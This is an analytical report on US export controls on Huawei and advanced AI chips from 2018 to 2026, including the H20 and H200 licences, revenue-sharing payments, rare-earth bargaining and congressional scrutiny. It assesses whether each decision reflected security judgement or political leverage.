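The argument that evidence and technology drove the decisions rests mainly on the rules that officials wrote. They listed Huawei after a detailed indictment and closed a gap that foreign factories had exposed. They also treated 4G and 5G differently, and kept this distinction under the next president. BIS argues that refusing to license widely available goods costs American companies money without denying Huawei anything, which would explain why it approved many sales while tightening the rules overall. On this view, an approval in 2020 and a revocation in 2024 can both be reasonable, because Huawei and its products had changed.

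The argument that the US used these decisions to bargain rests on their timing. Trump offered relief to ZTE in May 2018 and to Huawei in June 2019, both times while negotiating with Xi over trade. Neither company had become less risky in the weeks before. Huawei's listing in May 2019 came just after talks had stalled. This is consistent with an administration seeking leverage, but officials who thought Huawei dangerous might also have waited to list it until trade negotiators stopped objecting. The 2020 chip rules don't fit the pattern, because BIS imposed them while Washington was waiting for China to carry out a trade deal.

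The ZTE reversal was political on almost any reading, because Trump gave the reason himself. The Osaka promise was probably political too. The technical explanation is stronger for the 2020 rules. Congressional pressure seems a more likely cause of the 2024 revocations than a new danger from phone and laptop chips. The January 2021 refusals could have been political or technical, and it is hard to tell which without the licence applications, which are confidential by law.

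## AI chips and trade talks with China, October 2022 to November 2025

In October 2022, while officials were still arguing over Huawei's phone chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to stop every buyer in China from getting the most powerful AI chips. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required licences for these chips and set a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and track its citizens. The rule covered civilian buyers too because China deliberately merges civilian research with its defence industry, which makes it hard for an exporter to tell where a chip will end up.

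The Wire China, a news outlet that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. That August, China held large military exercises after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In the same month, officials privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that its A100 and H100 chips now needed licences. A former official said the exercises had created an "enabling environment" but that the controls were not a response to them. The crisis may explain when the controls were introduced, but it doesn't explain their purpose, since Biden had approved them months earlier.

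Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. This broader aim was still a security argument, because preserving military superiority is one of the aims Congress set for export controls. But it gave officials a reason to deny chips to a Chinese company regardless of how it planned to use them.

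### The 2022 threshold and the chips designed to fall below it

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. Nvidia's A100 met both tests. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992.

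Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing the connection between chips. Its A800, a version of the A100 for China, connected at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Tom's Hardware reported that by late 2023 Chinese companies were training AI on the H800 without significant problems, even though training large AI models takes thousands of connected chips and a slower connection should have hindered it.

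Officials spent months arguing over a new limit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one of The Wire China's sources, but the other three agencies and the White House rejected this. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. BIS said chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications, Export Compliance Daily reported.

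The 2023 revision looks like a response to evidence from Chinese companies that the first rule did not do what BIS intended. Nvidia lost sales under the new rule, and Beijing made no concession in return.

### Calculating a chip's TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance (TPP) under that name. The formula is:

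TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually advertise the doubled figure, so a buyer can multiply that figure by the bit length to get the formula's result.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. That is 148 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8, or 2,368. A chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length, but the H20 scores the same at 16 bits because it performs half as many operations per second.

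BIS also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could buy many small, efficient chips that were each under the TPP limit and combine them. Data-centre chips need a licence for China if they fall into any of these rows:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
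| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H20 has a density of 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). It falls 32 points short of the TPP threshold in the third row and 0.3 short of the density threshold in the fourth. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

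Under the new formula, BIS no longer measured connection speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 a connection of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the A800. BIS had also never measured how fast a chip reads its memory, and the H20 reads 4 terabytes per second. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank critical of such sales, explains that memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can run a finished AI model. The H20 was therefore still well suited to running models, though much weaker than the H100 for training.

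### The H20 licence and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory speed or connection speed, and that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and later recorded $4.5 billion.

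The April license requirement is easy to explain as a response to risk, although the government imposed it during a tariff fight and could have intended it as leverage. The letter dealt with the two properties that the 2023 formula had missed, and members of Congress from both parties had been asking for controls on the H20 since January.

In mid-July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the change was part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

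Lutnick's second argument is a serious one. If Chinese companies could easily buy comparable chips from Huawei, refusing the H20 would cost Nvidia money without denying China much. The Institute for Progress disputes this in its analysis of the H200, a stronger chip that the administration allowed to be sold to China in December 2025. It estimated that China would make only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, too few to meet its own demand, so American chips would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Chinese chips. In any case, Huawei's chips and the arguments about dependence predated the magnet deal, which was new in July.

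BIS didn't issue any licences immediately after the assurance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House on 6 August, and BIS began issuing them within days. Nvidia and its competitor AMD, which wanted to sell its MI308 chip, had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated a lower share.

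The August arrangement is a stronger case of politicization than the ZTE settlement. The ZTE money was a penalty, whereas the August payment did nothing to make the H20 safer, and Trump personally bargained with the applicant over the amount.

The deal produced little trade. Chinese officials suspected that the chips could contain tracking devices. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese regulators later banned imports of the H20, apparently to help domestic manufacturers.

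### Was the 15% payment legal?

ECRA bans any fee connected with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Critics argued that a payment in exchange for a licence was such a fee. A defender could answer that Nvidia would pay on its sales, after BIS had processed the application, and that BIS is allowed to attach conditions to licences. But the ban would have little effect if BIS could avoid it by collecting the money later.

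The Constitution also forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the services the port provided. A 15% share of revenue is also based on value, and the government was not providing a service that cost anywhere near that much.

The administration did not publish a full legal defence. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. Trump defended the arrangement as a fair return to the country for allowing the sale of an old chip. Lawyers saw two better arguments that the government could make:

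- **The companies agreed to pay.** A tax is compulsory, and Nvidia could have avoided the payment by not selling the H20 to China. However, it could not make the sales without a licence, so its choice was between paying and losing the market.
- **The chips come from Taiwan.** A chip that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to China may not count as exported "from any State". This might answer the constitutional objection, but it doesn't help with ECRA's fee ban, which applies to applications wherever the chips are made.

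A legal challenge was unlikely because the companies with the clearest grounds to sue also wanted the licences. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. Without a published rule, it was also unclear what anyone else could challenge.

### Rare earths and the controls of May 2025

China had strong leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. It said the metals had military uses and that it wanted to prevent proliferation. The metals do have military uses, but China had exported them for decades without this requirement.

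The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva on 12 May. The United States soon accused China of approving rare-earth licences too slowly, and China objected to an American warning against using Huawei's AI chips. In late May the United States retaliated with export controls, mostly through letters to individual companies. It later lifted those controls as part of a bargain with China. That autumn it imposed and then lifted a rule on subsidiaries, also as part of a bargain.

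| American control | Imposed | Eased |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the H20 | April 2025 | July: promise of approval |
| Licences for chip-design software | Late May | Early July |
| Suspension of licences for engines for China's C919 airliner | Late May | Early July |
| Licences for ethane | Late May and early June | Early July |
| Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | 29 September | 10 November: suspended |

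There were obvious reasons to control some of these goods. Engineers use software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to design advanced chips, and jet engines contain technology that could help a military programme. But officials knew this before May, and when they restored the sales in July, they did not announce any finding about the buyers that made the sales safer. The restoration came after the two governments had agreed in London on a plan to resume rare earth shipments.

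Ethane is a gas that factories turn into plastics. Enterprise Products, which ships it from Texas, told investors that BIS considered ethane exports to China an unacceptable military risk. China was the largest foreign buyer, and some of its plants were designed to run on American ethane, so the licence requirement gave Washington leverage. It's hard to see how the gas posed a serious military danger, especially one that disappeared in about six weeks.

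The best defence of these controls is that China had acted first. A shortage of magnets could have stopped American factories, including some that make weapons, and the threat of further controls may have helped restore supplies. The bargain could therefore be good for American security. Even so, BIS didn't base its licence decisions on the goods or their users, since the same ethane became acceptable once China changed its policy on magnets.

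### The rule on subsidiaries

The Entity List used to cover only the organisations it named. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and buy through it, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. On 29 September 2025 BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Their stakes were added together, so a supplier owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another was covered, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*.

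The rule had a clear security purpose, and the US Treasury already used a similar test for financial sanctions. But it required exporters to investigate who owned each customer instead of checking a name against a list. Transport Topics, carrying Bloomberg's reporting, said career staff had warned Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement. A person familiar with the bureau denied this.

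On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls and cited the American rule as part of its justification. The controls applied to foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much like the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

Trump and President Xi Jinping settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Two days later, the White House announced that it would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). China suspended its October controls in exchange and promised general licences, which cover many shipments at once, for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* described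 this as effectively removing some Chinese controls in place since 2023.

The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which it would return automatically. In *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that the text also allowed for an extension, and suggested that the rule might continue to serve as a bargaining tool.

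On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had extended the Busan truce to 10 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). Exporters waited more than six weeks to learn whether the extension covered the Affiliates Rule. On 9 November, the last day of the rule's original suspension, BIS announced that it had extended the suspension to the same date as the truce.

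*A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (Dechert, 2026) notes that BIS neither repealed nor changed the rule and postponed considering public comments. BIS gave no substantive reason for the extra two months, according to *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A listed company's subsidiary was as useful for evading controls in November 2026 as in September 2025. The suspension followed the trade calendar, although the original rule may well have been an honest attempt to stop evasion.

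Some controls stayed in place or tightened during the trade talks. On 29 August 2025, while the earlier truce was in force, BIS announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send equipment to their factories in China. That autumn, Trump also refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a version of its newest chips. He was willing to bargain over the H20 and the Affiliates Rule but treated the most powerful chips differently, which is consistent with a judgement based on risk.

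### The 2025 licensing backlog

Many exporters with no part in these negotiations were also waiting for licenses. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that officials considered the delays the worst in more than 30 years. The Wire China wrote that tens of thousands of applications were stuck, which seems high for a bureau that processed nearly 38,000 in all of fiscal 2023.

Bloomberg later obtained better figures, which show that BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025 than in 2024. A person familiar with the bureau blamed the decline on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

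The arithmetic supports this defence surprisingly well. If BIS processed 100 applications in 2024, a 15% fall in applications would leave 85 for 2025, and losing 43 days to the shutdown would reduce that to about 75. This assumes that licensing stopped completely on those days and that BIS would otherwise have kept up with demand.

But the shutdown began on 1 October, so it cannot explain the complaints of that summer or the 76-day average for chip exports to allies in the first half of the year. Fewer applications should also have made BIS faster.

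Staffing explains part of the delay. Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in the unit that handles licences had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had been turned over since the start of 2025. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing had also left. New employees could not quickly replace people who had spent a decade learning which machine tools or chips were dangerous.

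Management decisions probably mattered more in the early months. Shortly after the administration took office, officials told licensing staff to pause processing applications, and the pause was still in effect in March, according to Bloomberg. Kessler told a staff meeting in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing. He reportedly demanded a veto over nearly all of the hundred-plus licences the bureau handles each day. When companies complained about delays, he told them to call him to get a licence approved, according to people familiar with the matter.

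The White House defended closer supervision as the end of "rubberstamping". New leaders may have good reason to check whether their staff approve too much, and a short pause at the start would be a normal way to do so. But the delays also affected older chips for Canada, Japan and Britain, where closer review was unlikely to find much danger.

Trade policy better explains the delays in sales to China. One former official told The Wire China that the administration would do little on export controls until Trump had finished most of his trade agenda. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration had for months been quietly preventing BIS from taking harsh action against China. But a plan to please Beijing would not explain the delays in sales to Canada or in the H20 licences that Beijing had been promised. The wider backlog looks more like poor management made worse by staff losses than a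 bargaining tactic.

The backlog still made political access more valuable, because Huang could take his case to the president while a small manufacturer of radar equipment had to wait. A backlog like this favours companies with connections even if officials don't intend it to.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf

Biden's officials had tried to settle chip sales to the rest of the world with a formula. They worried that Chinese companies would obtain chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups:

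- The United States' closest partners, 18 countries and territories including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries had a cap, which some approved data-centre companies could exceed. The standard allowance was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained subject to a presumption of denial.

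A published cap would have left officials less room to bargain over each sale. But the choice of which countries to cap was partly political. Poland, Portugal and Israel were capped despite their close ties to Washington, and they complained. Nvidia criticized the rule as a "200+ page regulatory morass" drafted in secret.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. BIS had not formally done so by that autumn, so the text remained in the regulations. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *Was It a Bird?* (2025) that it was still confusing exporters.

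The announcement came on the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia to begin a tour of the Gulf. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. The UAE, which had already promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, agreed with Trump to build a huge AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department said the UAE had also committed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

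The chip approvals came later. In September, Microsoft received licences to ship more Nvidia chips to its data centres in the UAE. On 19 November, the day after Trump received Saudi Arabia's crown prince at the White House, Commerce approved sales to the UAE company G42 and the Saudi company Humain of up to 35,000 each of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or their equivalent. Saudi Arabia had just raised its investment pledge to almost $1 trillion.

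Commerce said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS for a time in Trump's first term, argued that confidential conditions for each buyer were stricter than national caps and that the approach "threaded the needle", Transport Topics reported. She has a point, because a cap limits how many chips a country gets but doesn't show where they go. A licence can require inspections and bar Chinese customers.

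An Emirati data centre in Texas, however, doesn't make chips in Abu Dhabi any less likely to reach China. The investment pledges were therefore a kind of payment, even though the money would go to American projects and not to the Treasury. The months of delay before the approvals suggest that officials also negotiated over security. Because the conditions are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the Gulf buyers satisfied BIS's concerns about diversion or whether Washington accepted the risk because of the investments.

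## The H200 licences, December 2025 to November 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. This went further than licensing the H20, which Nvidia had built to fall below the American limits, because those limits were meant to keep chips like the H200 out of China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for the decision, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of its H200 sales to China, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

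Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Officials may lawfully weigh these economic benefits, but none concerns what a Chinese buyer would do with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) also gave a security reason, describing the president's aim as strengthening national security.

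Officials were working on applications before BIS published any conditions. On 6 January 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government was "working feverishly" on them, according to The Straits Times' *US government is 'working feverishly' on Nvidia licences for China*. A week later, BIS issued a rule, effective 15 January, that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips exported from the United States to China and Macau.

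Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, argued that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". He had a point, because the H200 dates from 2023 and Nvidia had since released a stronger generation of chips. But a chip that is old by American standards can still be valuable in China if Chinese companies can't make or buy anything as good.

### The conditions in the January rule

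The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what an exporter must show to get case-by-case review. The bureau still applies a presumption of denial to applications that do not meet these requirements.

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and read its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
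- The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity that American customers need.
- The exporter's total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use at home, measured in TPP.
- Before export, an independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there and confirm the chip's specifications.
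- The chips may not go to military users or weapons programmes, or to anyone on the Entity List. Such users may not have remote access either.
- The exporter must tell BIS how the buyer screens its own customers and how it physically protects the chips.
- If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must name the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not pass on AI models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

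The performance ceiling is nearly nine times the H20's TPP of 2,368, and both the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below it. The rule also limits memory speed, which BIS had left out of its 2023 formula.

The volume limit applies to each product separately. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can send up to 500,000 to China, and AMD's chip has its own allowance. The limit keeps China's supply of each chip below America's, but it still allows large exports of a chip that has sold well in the United States.

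The rule relies heavily on what buyers tell exporters. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, by any method it chooses. But unlike the safeguard plans for supercomputers, the published text doesn't require a buyer to keep usage logs or admit American inspectors. Individual licences may include stricter conditions.

### How the government collected 25%

The January rule does not require a payment, although *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) describes the 25% share as one of its conditions. The government used a tariff instead. When BIS changed its licensing policy, the United States also raised tariffs on semiconductors defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

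Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan and would owe no American tariff if they went straight to China. But case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). To qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing, pay the tariff, and then send them on to China. The Washington Post described the same route, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*.

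The importer owes a tariff to customs when the chips enter the country, whereas a licence fee would be due to BIS for handling the application. The tariff puts the government in a better legal position than the 15% share of H20 revenue did, because the bans on licence fees and export taxes don't obviously cover a tax on imports.

Critics can answer that the difference is mostly formal. An H200 bound for China enters the United States only because the licensing rule requires it. Testing has some security value, since it could catch an exporter shipping a stronger chip than it declared. But a trusted laboratory in Taiwan could take the same measurements, and then there would be no import to tax.

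Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland and Ford. A 25% tariff on that amount would be about $600 million, if customs valued the chips at their sale price. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reported that some former officials objected to negotiating national security decisions in return for revenue or trade concessions. It also suggested that Congress could examine whether the government has the authority to take a share of licensed sales.

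### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its power under ECRA to release confidential records of 21 applications by Nvidia and AMD. The records run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. The two companies had asked to send 3,444,160 chips to Chinese customers, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the same figure for approved chips.

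| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June 2026 |
| All others | About 2.3 million | About 608,000 | |

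Alibaba alone requested more than a quarter of all the chips and received 8% of what it requested. This lowered the overall approval rate, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that BIS refused three-quarters of the applications.

A cap probably explains much of the gap. In May, Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that the licence terms let each approved customer buy up to 75,000 chips, citing two people familiar with the matter. Alibaba got 75,000. Tencent got 75,000 from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). BIS seems to have accepted these buyers and then capped their purchases. A fixed cap is easy to administer and limits how much computing power any one company gains, but it doesn't reflect differences in risk between buyers.

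The 26% also can't be compared with BIS's usual refusal rate, because it is a share of chips and the refusal rate is a share of applications, whatever their size. BIS denied 2% of applications in fiscal 2023, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025).

BIS refused some applications outright, including some for data centres in Southeast Asia. The January rule kept a presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China when the chips would go to another country, which would explain those refusals. A Chinese company could therefore get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai but faced a presumption of denial for one in Malaysia. This is odd as a judgement of risk, because Washington presumably has more influence over Malaysia's government than over China's. Officials may have worried that chips would be harder to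 trace outside China.

### The Pentagon's list and the installers

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approvals for 272,000 chips, about 31% of the total. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Headlines about sales to listed companies are partly misleading because only Tencent was on the list as of 11 May, though Tencent accounts for more than half of the 272,000 chips. The Pentagon had added the other three in February before withdrawing that version of the list, so any official who approved them after that had some warning.

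The January rule bars military users as the EAR define them. It doesn't mention the Pentagon's list, which is separate from BIS's Entity List. BIS could therefore approve sales to Tencent without breaking its own rule if it decided that Tencent didn't meet the EAR definition. The Defense Department helps review licence applications, so its recommendation on Tencent would be the best evidence of whether BIS overrode a warning.

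Critics in Congress also focused on the risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the approved user. Nvidia and AMD rated this risk as "low" in every application. But Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* reports that many of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix or Aivres as possible installers of the equipment. New York Times reporters had visited the Chinese offices of Maginfra and New Matrix and found them empty. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, called those two "fake companies". The newspaper had also reported that Aivres was a subsidiary of a Chinese firm under US sanctions.

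In April Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. Dhar reported that Lettall had ties to Megaspeed, a data-centre company under criminal investigation over possible chip smuggling to China. According to RedState, Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and never will.

Nvidia's low-risk ratings are poor evidence of what BIS believed, because an exporter has an interest in describing its sale as safe. The newspaper first raised concerns about the installers in September and October 2026, months after the applications, so reviewers didn't have its findings. But BIS had told exporters in May 2025 to treat an empty office as a warning sign. Nvidia either didn't check its installers properly or didn't see the problem.

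BIS defended its decisions by citing the January rule, which it said "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. According to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, BIS also said it had given Congress both the approved and the rejected applications. That makes these figures more useful than those Congress released on Huawei in 2021, which left out pending applications that BIS was set to deny. Nvidia said the approvals followed a review of more than half a year and came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

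### Why few chips reached China

U.S. records marked the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Reuters had found in mid-May that about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance and JD.com, had approval to buy H200s, but that Nvidia hadn't delivered any.

The main obstacle was the Chinese government. Reuters reported that Chinese companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which feared that imports would weaken its efforts to build a domestic chip industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the same reason in April, when he told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government had not yet let companies buy the chips. One source said that unspecified changes on the American side had also contributed to Beijing's shift. The American conditions were another obstacle, because buyers had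 to show that they had adequate security procedures.

China allowed some purchases in the quarter that ended in July, and sales grew in the next quarter, but only to about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Stanciuc reported that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong in November while Beijing held back import approvals. On 17 November, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, even those the United States had licensed, but Nvidia didn't say why.

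China's import restrictions weaken Lutnick's argument that chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If Beijing admits only enough American chips to cover what its own industry can't yet supply, the sales can't sustain that dependence, and American policy has little influence over how long it lasts.

### Pressure for speed inside the review

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve a sale over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc, who had not independently verified the report.

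The chair of the first review committee can lawfully approve a licence over another department's objection, subject to appeal. If Kessler's instruction only settled a disagreement at that stage, he stayed within the procedure, though he replaced the chair's judgement with his own. Discouraging departments from appealing would be more serious, but nobody has publicly alleged that he did so.

"Recent months" probably means the summer and autumn of 2026, but the committee's records stop on 11 May. The approvals in those records may have come before Kessler applied the pressure, so the two sets of evidence can't simply be combined.

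Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays an earlier account, from Semafor, of pressure from Nvidia. Semafor reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, joined a call in January with more than a dozen officials who were working on the terms for H200 exports. Teter reportedly told them he had been in a meeting with Trump and Huang about the subject and said, "He wants this to go fast".

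Officials were drafting terms that would require a seller to identify a buyer's cloud customers in advance and vet any buyer whose order exceeded a few thousand chips. Teter called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies and often change them in response to legitimate business concerns. It said that the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments all sign off on the final terms.

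BIS's reply is partly fair, because a company may know that a condition is unworkable when officials don't. Nvidia also didn't get everything it wanted, since the January rule makes exporters name remote users from eight places. But few exporters can tell licensing staff that they have just discussed the matter with the president. An official who hears that has a reason to give way even if the company's technical argument is weak.

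The pressure was slow to produce results. About five months passed between Trump's announcement and the mid-May reports that around ten companies had been cleared, whereas BIS averaged 38 days per application in fiscal 2023. The delay is some evidence that officials did real work on the conditions.

Efforts to tighten the controls also met resistance. According to sources cited in *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Trump approved new curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times, but Lutnick stalled them. If they are right, a president's approval isn't enough when the department that has to write the rule disagrees. BIS did, however, tighten the limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad in the week of the committee's release.

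### Was the decision political?

The licensing records are good evidence of who got approval and for how many chips. They show that BIS did not approve everything Nvidia asked for. They are much weaker evidence of motive, because several kinds of review could have produced the same result. For example, the cap of 75,000 chips per buyer could have come from officials who cared only about security and wanted to limit the danger, or from officials who were under orders to make the sales happen and wanted to make them easier to defend.

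The events around the records are stronger evidence of motive. Trump announced the decision before BIS had written the security conditions, gave economic reasons for it, and attached a payment. He then invited Huang on his May trip to Beijing for a summit with President Xi, which raised hopes that the stalled sales would go ahead. Nobody published evidence that Chinese buyers had become safer, and the Pentagon's view of several of them was getting worse.

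The best rival explanation is that American technology had advanced. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and the volume and supply conditions were a reasonable way to preserve an American lead. This explains why officials might choose the H200 over a newer chip, but not the payment, which would be the same for a car maker as for a missile laboratory.

The decision to open the market to the H200 was therefore probably political, but many of the conditions look like an honest attempt to limit the harm. Determining whether the individual licences were political would require the departments' recommendations and the evidence they had about each buyer.

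### Congress responds

In December 2025 two Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, used their right under ECRA to demand the licence applications, approvals, conditions and supporting evidence, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from Meeks' office.

Mast, a Republican, went further by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December. It would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, as it already does for large arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered chips at least as capable as the H20.

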